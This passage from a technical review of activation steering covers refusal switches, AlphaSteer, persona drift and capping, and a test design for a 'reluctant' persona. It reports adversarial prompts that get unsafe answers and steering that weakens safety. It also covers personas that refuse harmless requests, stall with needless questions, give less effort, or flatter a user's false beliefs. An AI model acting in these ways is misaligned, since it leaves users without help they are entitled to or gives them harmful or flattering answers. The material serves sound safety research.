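Switching the persona off is the better choice for avoiding false refusals, but neither design helps when the switch misses a harmful request. If the switch misses a share m of harmful requests, and those are otherwise typical, the unsafe-answer rate is

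(1 − m) × (rate without the persona) + m × (rate with the persona)

*Persona Non Grata* found that Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe-answer rate was 3.3% with a neutral prompt and averaged 61.8% with steered personas. Kwon and colleagues tested switches for the same model that measure how closely a prompt's activation aligns with the refusal direction. A switch that averaged this signal over all layers missed 23.5% of harmful requests. Combined with the rates above, that would give an unsafe-answer rate of about 17%. A switch that used only the last layer missed 11.2%, which would give about 10%, but more harmless requests triggered it.

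These estimates are rough because the two studies used different harmful requests. The true rates could well be higher, since the model was probably already less likely to refuse the requests that this kind of switch misses.

### Leaving harmless requests almost unchanged

AlphaSteer computes a different push for each activation, so it needs no on/off switch. Sheng and colleagues also designed it for refusal. With Δ for a matrix of learned numbers, the operation is

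h′ = h + λΔh

They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to a refusal vector for harmful ones.

The researchers first record activations for many harmless requests and find the directions that these activations hardly use, called the null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation in those directions. They then use regression to find a second matrix, M, that turns what is left of harmful activations into the refusal vector. The complete intervention is Δ = MP.

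Suppose harmless requests give activations such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), where the second number is always zero. P then sets the first number to zero and keeps the second. The harmless activation (5, 0) becomes (0, 0), so it gets no push whatever M contains. A harmful activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), which M can turn into a push towards refusal. In a real model, harmless activations use almost every direction a little, so Sheng and colleagues treat the least-used directions as unused. This leaves a small push on harmless requests.

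They tested the method on 100 harmful requests, each disguised with seven kinds of adversarial prompt. The table shows the share of these that each model blocked, followed by its average score on four tests that contain only harmless requests:

| | Llama-3.1-8B: blocked | Llama: harmless tests | Qwen2.5-7B: blocked | Qwen: harmless tests | Gemma 2 9B: blocked | Gemma: harmless tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
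| No steering | 48.0% | 67.1 | 20.6% | 77.6 | 24.7% | 63.8 |
| Refusal vector always on | 100% | 29.1 | 100% | 19.7 | 99.4% | 2.4 |
| CAST | 80.6% | 30.2 | 67.3% | 30.1 | 73.0% | 25.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 67.3 | 97.3% | 75.9 | 98.2% | 62.4 |

AlphaSteer blocked almost as many harmful requests as a constant refusal vector, with little loss on the harmless tests. On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the share the models answered fell by only 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. But one kind of adversarial prompt still succeeded 37% of the time in Llama. Sheng and colleagues caution that they don't know how well AlphaSteer works in larger models or in models that reason before answering.

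An engineer might combine AlphaSteer with a persona vector, using one for refusal and the other for style. But the persona changes the activations that AlphaSteer reads. If h comes from a harmless request and Δh is zero, adding the persona vector v first gives

Δ(h + v) = Δh + Δv = Δv

Unless Δv is also zero, every harmless request now gets the same extra push, which could cause false refusals. Including activations from the steered persona when finding the null space should reduce this problem.

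The engineer could instead reverse the method, so it adds the persona on harmless requests and does almost nothing on harmful ones. This would suit a style edit better in principle, because refusals of familiar harmful requests would stay the same. However, harmful and harmless requests have a lot in common, such as grammar and vocabulary. If the method must avoid every direction that harmful requests involve, too few may remain to produce the persona reliably. The method could also still add the persona on harmful requests unlike those in the sample.

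### Does protecting refusal explicitly help?

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested whether steering can reduce false refusals without weakening refusals of harmful requests. They tried five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the version without explicit control, they used answers to harmless requests as examples of wanted behaviour and false refusals as examples of unwanted behaviour. The version with explicit control added refusals of harmful requests to the wanted examples.

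One of the five methods has explicit control built in. It computes one vector for false refusal and another for refusal of harmful requests, then removes the overlap from the first. The table compares this method with a difference of averages under explicit control. The figures are changes from the unsteered model, in percentage points:

| | Harmless requests answered | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on adversarial requests |
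|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, difference of averages | +8 | −4 | −28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, overlap removed | +9 | −3 | −25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, difference of averages | +10 | −2 | −16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, overlap removed | +7 | +5 | −12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, difference of averages | +32 | −8 | −15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, overlap removed | +28 | +1 | −9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, difference of averages | +18 | +4 | −16 |
| Gemma-2-2B, overlap removed | +9 | +4 | −10 |

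The models mostly stayed safe on plain harmful requests, but all of them became easier to manipulate with adversarial wording. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the difference of averages lowered the share of safe responses to adversarial requests from 55% to 27%. Removing the overlap reduced this loss of safety in all four models but did not fully prevent it in any of them.

Goyal and Daumé report surprisingly similar results with and without explicit control. This may be partly because they chose the steering strength and position that best increased answers to harmless requests without also increasing answers to harmful ones. The version without explicit control therefore seems to have had some protection too.

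The paper's explanation for the failure is that adversarial wording moved the activations for harmful requests close to those for harmless ones, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also acted on the disguised harmful ones. The same problem could affect any method that relies on telling the two apart. AlphaSteer's results suggest that this doesn't always make such methods fail, although AlphaSteer was used to push models towards refusal, not away from it.

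Applying this to style is again an inference. A humour vector might damage safety behaviour less, because it isn't designed to make a model more willing to answer, but only tests with adversarial wording could confirm that.

### Limiting drift from the default persona

The default assistant persona already refuses most plain harmful requests, so another approach is to keep a model from moving too far from it. Lu and colleagues measured this distance in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

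The researchers began by mapping 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model classified how fully each answer reflected the role. The researchers discarded answers that didn't reflect it, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The main direction was very similar in all three models. Characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end, while reviewers, analysts and the default assistant persona were at the other. This led the researchers to define the Assistant Axis:

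a = (average activation for the default persona) − (average of the role vectors)

The axis seems to partly exist before a model learns to be an assistant. The researchers recorded activations from the version of Gemma without assistant training as it processed the same answers, and found almost the same main directions. When they steered two models without this training towards the assistant end of the axis, the models more often described their job as a supportive or professional one, such as therapist or consultant, and less often gave it a religious purpose.

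#### What happened when models moved away

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of steering away from the default assistant persona by asking the trained models to play 50 roles close to it, such as lawyer and debugger. Without steering, the models typically still identified themselves as AI. When steered away from the assistant persona, they more often claimed to be someone or something else, and Qwen often invented a birthplace or years of work experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose. A designer who only steers away from the assistant persona therefore can't choose which character replaces it.

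The researchers also used adversarial prompts that told a model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. These prompts produced unsafe answers 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same questions without a character. Steering towards the assistant end lowered these rates significantly. The models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the improvement. Steering away from that end raised the rates slightly.

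#### How drift arose in conversation

Models can also drift from their default persona without any steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default persona when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

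The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but it predicted the change from the previous answer poorly (R² of 0.10). The position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just asked than on where the model was before. The messages that caused drift included requests for a particular authorial voice, emotional disclosures, and demands that the model reflect on its own nature. The users were simulated, and real users may behave differently.

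In a further test, the models played a role in the first turn and received a harmful question in the second. The further a model had drifted from the default persona in the first turn, the more often it gave an unsafe answer in the second, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Playing a demon led to more unsafe answers than playing an angel, although the two roles were about equally far from the default persona.

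#### What capping did

Lu and colleagues then set a minimum for the model's position along the axis, a method they call activation capping. With a normalised to length 1 and τ for the minimum, the operation is

h′ = h + max(τ − h · a, 0) a

If τ is 5 and an activation's position is 2, the method adds 3 along the axis. If the position is already 7, it adds nothing.

The researchers capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to late part of each network. Unsafe answers to the adversarial persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. A 60% reduction from a rate of 65% would still leave 26% of answers unsafe. The researchers chose the layers and the cap using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

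Capping might also help with sycophancy. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously. A few such cases can't show how often capping prevents this behaviour.

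### Would capping also block a wanted persona?

The ability tests don't show whether this is possible, because none of them requires the model to stay in character. The only direct evidence is a conversation in which the user told Qwen to play a broker involved in insider trading. With capping, Qwen still took on the role, but it refused harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives. This is roughly what a designer would want from an unsavoury character in a story, but one conversation is little evidence.

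The cap would probably affect a reluctant persona more than most. In Llama, the traits least similar to the default persona included sarcastic, petty and flippant, and the least similar role was the procrastinator. Lu and colleagues also set the cap fairly strictly, at about the default persona's average position, so it would pull a character further from the assistant back to that level.

But capping changes only one direction. Suppose a persona vector has a cosine similarity of −0.5 with the Assistant Axis, and the activation starts exactly at the cap. Capping would cancel the part of the vector that points away from the assistant, but the rest would still have √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the original length. Much of the character could remain, unless its reluctant tone comes from the cancelled part.

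A designer could try a looser cap, set just below the persona's usual position when it answers harmless requests. This would allow the character but limit further drift. It might also give less protection, since the angel and the demon show that distance from the assistant doesn't determine whether a character is safe. No one appears to have tested this.

### Changing how a model refuses

A designer may also want the character to refuse in its own voice. The closest test of this is ALTSTEER, which Kwon and colleagues designed to replace flat refusals with refusals that explain the problem and suggest a safe alternative. The switch based on the refusal direction keeps it from acting on most harmless requests.

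ALTSTEER uses two vectors. The first, the refusal vector, is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests it refuses and on harmful requests it answers. Because both sets are harmful, this vector should depend less on the requests' content than the usual refusal direction does. For the second vector, the researchers prompted the model to refuse the same harmful requests in two ways, either with an explanation and an alternative or in one short sentence. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of refusal, then removed its component along the refusal vector.

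The steering changes as the answer goes on. At token i of a maximum of T, the two strengths are

refusal strength = r₀(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = s₀(1 + √(i/T))

In Llama-3.1-8B, r₀ was 1.5, s₀ was 1 and T was 512. At the first token, the refusal strength is close to 1.5 and the alternative strength is close to 1. By token 128, refusal has fallen to 0.75 and the alternative has risen to 1.5, so the answer should begin with a clear refusal and then become more helpful.

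The researchers tested each vector alone as well as both together. The table gives Llama's results, averaged over four sets of harmful requests. The last column is calculated from the other two. It is a share of all the requests, but it doesn't count unsafe answers that offered no alternative:

| | Offered a safe alternative | Offered any alternative | Offered an alternative and was unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
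| No steering | 22.4% | 24.5% | 2.1% |
| Refusal vector only | 23.0% | 24.4% | 1.4% |
| Alternative vector only | 50.0% | 66.6% | 16.6% |
| Both vectors | 61.1% | 74.6% | 13.5% |

ALTSTEER nearly tripled the share of safe alternatives, but it also increased unsafe answers of this kind about sixfold. Llama's refusal rate fell by only about one point or stayed the same on each of the four sets, so it hardly reflected this increase. An answer can begin with a refusal and then include something harmful, so a designer has to check the whole answer.

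The alternative vector was supposed to change only the manner of a refusal, and the researchers had removed its overlap with the refusal vector, but it still produced the most unsafe answers when used alone. This is further evidence that removing the overlap isn't enough, although the main results don't include a version with the overlap left in. Asking for alternatives changes what the model says as well as its tone, and a longer answer has more room for something harmful, so a vector that made a one-line refusal sound grumpy might be less risky.

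The benefit also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B already offered a safe alternative 84.3% of the time without steering, and ALTSTEER lowered this to 83.1%. On harmless requests, both models performed about as well as before, including on the maths problems that CAST had caused them to refuse.

### What no method has shown

No study has combined a chosen style with tests of all the behaviour that should stay the same. The table shows what the main tests of each method measured:

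| | Chosen style | Harmful requests | False refusal | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering three heads | Yes | No | No | No |
| CAST | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaSteer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explicit control of refusal | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Activation capping | One conversation | Yes | No | A few conversations |
| ALTSTEER | Form of refusals only | Yes | Yes | No |

Honesty is the largest gap in what these methods protect. A method could keep every refusal unchanged and still leave the model more likely to agree with a user's mistake, because a request to check some arithmetic isn't harmful and wouldn't trigger a switch built to detect harmful requests.

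Combining methods might work better than using one alone. For example, an engineer could steer only the three heads and switch the persona off when a request looks harmful. Izawa and colleagues describe such combinations as an open question. But each added method brings its own errors, and one could undo another. A persona vector, for instance, could change the activations that AlphaSteer reads.

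A convincing result would also have to show that the model kept the style. With a cap strict enough to restore the default assistant persona, the model would probably pass every safety test, but only because the cap had removed the character.

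## How would a reluctant persona be built and tested?

Nobody seems to have published a steering vector for reluctance, so the design below is a proposal that draws on studies of related behaviours. A reluctant character can grumble and still do the work, or it can do less of the work, and a vector made from carelessly chosen examples would probably produce both. The designer therefore needs examples in which the reluctant character always finishes harmless tasks, and tests for everything that should stay the same.

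### Four ways to be reluctant

Suppose a user asks how to find and stop a Python process that has hung. A reluctant model could respond in four ways:

| Behaviour | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Grumbling but finishing | "Again? ps for the number, then kill and the number. Add -9 if it hangs on." | The full answer |
| Giving less effort | "Use kill." | Part of the answer |
| Stalling with questions | "Which process? Which system? Have you tried waiting?" | Questions |
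| Declining | "Not my problem." | Nothing |

Of the four, only grumbling is purely a matter of style. But an actor told only to be "reluctant" could reasonably play any of them, so all four are implied effects by the actor test. *Control Vectors as Dispositional Traits*, a forum post, likens steering to making an actor improvise a person who constantly refuses to help. The designer therefore has to narrow the description. Perhaps the character complains about being asked but finishes every harmless task in full, asks a question only when it needs the answer, corrects users who are wrong, and declines harmful requests in the same surly voice.

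Complaining, finishing, asking and declining can also occur together. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, uses a judge model to label refusing, asking and answering separately, so one response can count as both asking and answering. A test of reluctance could likewise use a separate yes-or-no label for each of its four behaviours.

### A guarded character that dodged a sum

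The closest published persona to a reluctant one is a "distant crush", a character who is sometimes warm and sometimes guarded when texting a friend. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) produced it in Qwen3.5-4B by changing a single neuron, one of the numbers a layer computes before adding its output to the residual stream. To find the neuron, they wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages and compared the model's activations on the two sets.

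Three judge models rated how distant the replies were on a scale of 1 to 5. The averages were about 1.1 without steering, 1.2 to 2.0 when the researchers changed random neurons by the same amount, and 2.6 to 3.0 with the chosen neuron at a strength of 0.3. People may notice the difference less. The only human reviewer with recorded answers saw no difference in many of the pairs, but usually picked the steered reply as more distant when they did see one.

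The guarded character also stopped answering some questions. When asked for 9 times 6, it sometimes replied, "Who cares about math". It gave the answer in one of three trials at a steering strength of 0.3 and two of three at 0.4. Without steering, it answered in all three trials, and with random neurons in eight of nine. Every number it gave was correct, so the steering seems to have affected its willingness to answer rather than its arithmetic. There were very few trials, but they show how a change of manner can leave the user without an answer.

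The character prompt seems to matter too. Without it, the average task-completion score on six ordinary tasks fell only from 4.06 to 3.97 out of 5 at the same steering strength. A designer who plans to combine a vector with a character prompt should therefore test the two together.

The examples may explain the dodging. When the friend asks to meet again soon, the eager reply suggests tomorrow, while the guarded one says "Maybe next week. I am busy, but we will see." The replies differ in commitment as well as warmth, so the contrast includes some holding back. At a strength of 0.3, the character turned down an invitation but suggested an alternative, while at 0.6 it refused coldly every time.

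Chawla and Dhiman first compared guarded replies with assistant-style replies, and the neurons they found either had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. The method worked once both replies were in the character's own voice. This suggests that, for a reluctant persona, both replies in a contrast pair should come from the same character, one in a good mood and one in a bad mood.

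### When tone and effort get mixed up

Apathy is also similar to reluctance, and the usual instructions for producing it cover both tone and effort. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) lists five pairs of instructions for an apathetic persona. One specifies "a flat, disinterested tone", which is a matter of style. Others specify "minimal engagement" or brief responses, which could easily lead the model to leave things out. A vector made from these instructions would probably lower the quality of the model's work as well as flatten its tone.

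A vector built for another trait can pick up apathy. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares vectors made from contrasting answers with vectors made from contrasting reasons for those answers. For spontaneity, the vector made from reasons captured improvising and adapting. The vector made from answers also captured a dismissive "I don't care" stance, so the model could make the disorganised choice out of apathy rather than spontaneity. A reluctance vector could fail the same way, producing the expected grumbling by making the model care less about the task.

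Effort therefore needs its own measure. Length alone is not enough, because a surly answer can be short and complete. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an answer as lazy only if it is much shorter than the user asked for and misses at least one explicit requirement. For a persona meant to be terse, the missed requirement is the more important criterion.

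A model's self-reported motivation is a poor guide to its effort. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), a prompt that appealed to guilt raised Mistral 7B's self-reported motivation from 81.0 to 89.8, but its performance score stayed at 5.11. This is mildly encouraging for the designer, because it suggests a model can express more or less enthusiasm while doing equally good work.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories about a person who gives good advice on spreadsheets but whose body language suggests a dislike of them. The character never complains or does the job badly. After training, the model was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone. Steering may not have this effect, but training on examples with complete answers evidently doesn't guarantee that a dislike will affect only the character's manner. If a reluctant model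 will choose its own tasks, the designer should test those choices too.

### Questions instead of answers

Steering can make a model ask questions when it would otherwise have answered. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 100 short requests, such as one to comfort a friend whose father had just died. Llama 3.3 70B asked for clarification on 42 of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. He then took half of the requests and subtracted Llama's average activation on those it had answered from its average on those it had questioned. He added the resulting vector, normalised, at layer 40 while Llama responded to the other 50 requests:

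| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked instead of answering | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The text stayed fluent even at the strongest push, which was about as large as a typical activation at that layer. Removing the direction from every layer also reduced the number of responses with questions, from 21 of 50 to 9. When Jalal-Kamali swapped the two halves of the data and repeated the experiment, the number fell from 23 to 5. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 in the two runs. This is good causal evidence that one direction strongly influences whether Llama asks or answers.

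The direction may partly encode how vague a request is. Jalal-Kamali trained a classifier on Llama's activations to predict which requests Llama would question, and it was right 87% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that used the activations of a much smaller model, which had not written any of the responses, still reached 72%. Some of the questions were therefore probably reasonable, and removing the direction to prevent stalling might also make the model guess when it should ask.

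The experiment didn't involve a persona, so it doesn't show that a reluctance vector would cause stalling. Vectors for other traits can change how often a model asks questions, though. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a model that can search the web, run code or ask the user a question. Questions made up 78% of these actions without steering, 5% with an autonomy vector and 16% with a deference vector, although one might expect a deferential model to ask more. The designer can't predict this side effect from a trait's name, so they have to count the questions.

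### False refusals from persona prompts

A persona can also make a model decline harmless requests, even if nothing in its description suggests unwillingness. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open models 15 personas that consisted only of a gender, race, religion or disability. The models had to classify texts, for example by rating how offensive they were. None of these tasks is harmful, so every refusal was a false one. The table shows the refusal rate on the offensiveness task for five of the models, with the rates without a persona calculated from the differences the researchers report:

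| | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 87.4% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 17.3% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model affected refusal rates more than the choice of persona did. The task also mattered, with personas refusing an average of 14.7% of the time when rating offensiveness and 1.4% when judging whether one sentence follows from another. A persona that causes no false refusals in one model or on one kind of task may cause them in another. The prompts specified identities rather than moods, so the results are little help in predicting how often a surly persona would refuse.

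The researchers' method of counting refusals would also work poorly for a reluctant persona. Their detector checks the start of a response against a list of openings that includes "no," and "no.", so it would count "No. Use kill, not the power button" as a refusal but miss "Not my problem." A surly character often says no while helping, and can decline without the usual apologies, so the judge has to read the whole answer.

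### Writing the contrast pairs

An obvious contrast pair for reluctance sets eager help against refusal. Such a pair would give a vector for refusal with some tone mixed in. In a better pair, both answers contain the same information and only the mood differs:

| Request | Cheerful answer | Reluctant answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor pair:** How do I soft-boil an egg? | "Happy to help! Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." | "Work it out yourself." |
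| **Better pair:** How do I soft-boil an egg? | "Happy to help! Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." | "Eggs, is it? Six minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap." |
| **Harmful request:** Get me into my ex's email account. | "I'm sorry, but I can't help you get into someone else's account." | "No. It's someone else's account, and I'm not helping you get into it." |
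| **Wrong user:** Sydney is the capital of Australia, right? | "Good guess, but it's actually Canberra!" | "Canberra. Everyone says Sydney." |
| **Missing information:** Shorten this for me. | "Of course! Could you paste the text?" | "Shorten what? Paste the text." |

Suppose a model's activations have two numbers, the first rising with surliness and the second with refusal. A cheerful full answer is (1, 0), a surly full answer is (5, 0) and a surly refusal is (5, 4). Subtracting the cheerful answer from the surly refusal gives (4, 4), which is as much refusal as surliness, while subtracting it from the surly full answer gives (4, 0). If 10 pairs in 100 use the refusal, the average difference is (4, 0.4), so even a few such pairs leave some refusal in the vector.

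In the pair about the harmful request, both answers decline. With a cheerful refusal at (1, 4), the difference is again (5, 4) − (1, 4) = (4, 0), so the pair adds tone without adding refusal. If the reluctant side always complains and then complies, the vector could encode giving in despite an objection, which would be especially bad on a harmful request. Including pairs in which the character objects and then refuses might prevent this. Nobody appears to have tested whether such pairs protect refusal, so they don't replace the safety tests.

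The designer could write all the answers by hand or use Anthropic's automated pipeline, which has the model generate them. The pipeline's opposing instructions might be "Complain about being asked, but give a full and correct answer" and "Be cheerful, and give a full and correct answer". A judge model should discard any pair where one answer is less complete than the other. The complaints should also vary in subject and position. If every reluctant answer starts with its complaint, the vector may mostly change the opening words, and steering seems most likely to affect refusal there.

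Before using the vector, the designer can check whether the activation differences from individual pairs point in similar directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works better when they do. Comparing the average difference for harmless requests with the average for harmful ones would be particularly useful. If their cosine similarity is low, the model represents surly helping and surly refusing differently, and one vector may not produce both. The designer can also measure the vector's overlap with the refusal direction and with a direction for asking questions, and subtract either direction from the vector, although subtraction alone is unlikely to remove every effect on refusal.

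### Comparisons and measurements

The test needs several versions of the same model:

- **Unsteered**, to show what the model already does.
- **Prompted**, with a written description of the reluctant character.
- **Steered**, at four or five strengths.
- **Prompted and steered**, if the finished product will use both.
- **Steered with random vectors** of the same length, at the same strengths.

Several random vectors are better than one, because Chawla and Dhiman's three random neurons gave noticeably different results. To compare prompting with steering fairly, the designer should also find the steering strength at which readers rate the prompted and steered replies as equally reluctant.

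The designer should choose the layer and strength on one set of requests and run the final test on another. Every version of the model then gets the same requests, and the judge doesn't know which version wrote an answer:

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Tone | Ratings of reluctance from 0 to 100 |
| Task quality | The share of explicit requirements that each answer meets |
| Stalling | Questions the model asks when it already has the information it needs |
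| Refusal of harmless requests | Ordinary requests, plus harmless ones that look harmful |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Plain and adversarial wording, with the unsafe-answer rate judged on the whole answer |
| Accuracy | Factual questions with known answers |
| Response to user beliefs | Equal numbers of true and false claims, so that a merely contrary model doesn't score well |
| Long conversations | The same measures at the start, middle and end of about 20 turns |

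Existing test sets cover harmless requests that look harmful. According to Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, XSTest has 250 hand-written safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, while OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts that only seem toxic. Ordinary requests matter just as much for this persona, because a surly character might refuse them simply because it is unwilling to help, even if it doesn't mistake them for harmful ones.

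Long conversations are harder to compare because each version of the model builds on its own earlier replies. A surly answer at turn 3 may make the model surlier at turn 10, even if the vector's direct effect stays the same throughout. The designer could let some conversations run naturally to see what users would experience. In others, the designer could give every version the same history before the final request to isolate the vector's direct effect.

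#### Checking the judge model

Judge models can probably tell grumbling from declining. In another part of Jalal-Kamali's study, a prompt told the models to leave ethics out of their advice. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes criticised the instruction but gave the advice anyway, while GPT-5 more often refused to give it. Judge models agreed well on which had happened, with a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Agreement was only 0.41 when they had to distinguish three degrees of compliance. Judges may therefore have more trouble with partial effort, which is a good reason to use a checklist of requirements instead of a general impression.

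These figures measure agreement between models, and Jalal-Kamali used no human raters. He found that judges' labels can depend on what their instructions include about a test. Judges repeated their original label 96.3% of the time with the same instructions, but 86.6% when he removed a note about what each request was meant to probe. A designer who tells the judge "this persona should be reluctant" may get the expected result for that reason alone.

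People should therefore label a few hundred answers as well, without knowing which version wrote them. The sample must include answers from every version, because the judge's errors may depend on tone. Suppose the judge mistakes 5% of surly but complete answers for refusals and makes no such mistake with cheerful ones. The false refusal rate would appear to rise by about 5 points even if the model refused no additional requests. At least two people should label each answer, to measure how often humans disagree.

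### How many requests are enough?

Suppose the unsteered model refuses 96 of 100 harmful requests and the reluctant one refuses 90 of another 100. The difference is 6 points, and the usual 95% margin of error for two independent samples is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of requests in each sample. With 0.96, 0.90 and 100, this comes to 0.07, or 7 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 1, so the test can't even establish that refusal fell. With 1,000 requests in each sample and the same rates, the margin is about 2 points, and the fall is then clearly more than chance.

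Giving both versions the same requests can reduce the margin, because it removes the risk that one version happened to get harder ones. Only the requests on which the two versions behave differently then matter. With b for the number that only the unsteered model refused and c for the number that only the steered model refused, the difference is (b − c)/n, and its margin is

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

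The same fall from 96 to 90 can arise in different ways. The p-value in the last column, from McNemar's exact test, is the chance of a split at least this uneven if steering had no effect on refusal:

| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Margin | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | ±4.7 points | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | ±6.1 points | 0.11 |
| 10 | 4 | ±7.2 points | 0.18 |

Pairing helps most when steering moves almost every changed answer in the same direction. The last row is close to what unrelated refusals in the two versions would produce, and pairing gains nothing there. Jalal-Kamali used this test for the experiment that removed Llama's question-asking direction. In the first half of the data, Llama's response changed from a question to an answer on 14 requests and the other way on 2, which gives a p-value of 0.004 from only 50 requests.

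Several answers to the same request don't count as separate requests, because they tend to resemble each other. If an engineer collects m answers to each request and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of independent answers they are worth is roughly

total answers / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 100 requests, ten answers to each and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same request, the 1,000 answers give only about as much information as 180 independent ones. Writing more requests is better than collecting more answers to each.

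A designer who wants to claim that refusal didn't change needs more than a non-significant result, since a small test will often miss a real fall. It helps to decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, say 2 points. If, across 1,000 requests, steering turned 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals, the estimated change would be zero, plus or minus 1.2 points, which rules out a 2-point fall. With 100 requests and 2 changes each way, the margin would be 3.9 points, too wide to rule out a 2-point fall. Small tests can also miss rare failures. If a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests, a test with 100 of them would find no unsafe answers about 13% of the time.

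Testing many things at once can produce false positives. Eight measures at five strengths make 40 comparisons, and about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The designer can limit this by naming the main measures in advance and running the final test at only one or two strengths.

### Reading the results

No single score can identify a purely stylistic change. The combination of scores can, if the answers sound more reluctant and nothing else moves:

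| | Harmless tasks finished | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | Same | Same | Same |
| Lower effort | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Stalling | Fewer, with more questions | Same | Same |
| False refusal | Fewer | More | Same or more |
| Weaker safety | Same | Same or fewer | Fewer, with more unsafe answers |

If steering changes only style, accuracy and the model's response to users' beliefs should also stay the same. If the random vectors cause much the same changes as the reluctance vector, the remedy is to lower the steering strength or use a different layer rather than create new contrast pairs.

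More refusals of harmful requests count as better safety only if refusals of harmless ones stay low. Weaker safety can be harder to spot in this persona than in most, because the character might say "I really shouldn't be doing this" and then give a harmful answer. A judge that looked for signs of unwillingness would count that as a refusal, so the unsafe-answer rate is a better measure than the refusal rate.

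The results may also change with steering strength. If readers notice the reluctant tone at a strength of 2 and false refusals begin to rise only at 4, the designer can use 2. If false refusals rise before anyone notices the tone, no strength will produce a noticeable tone without them, and the designer should check the contrast pairs for unfinished tasks and hidden refusals. Braun and colleagues found that steering often has the opposite of its intended effect on individual examples, so the average could stay the same even if the model starts refusing some requests and answering others it used to refuse. Reading the answers that changed is the surest way to find out what kind of reluctance the vector has produced.
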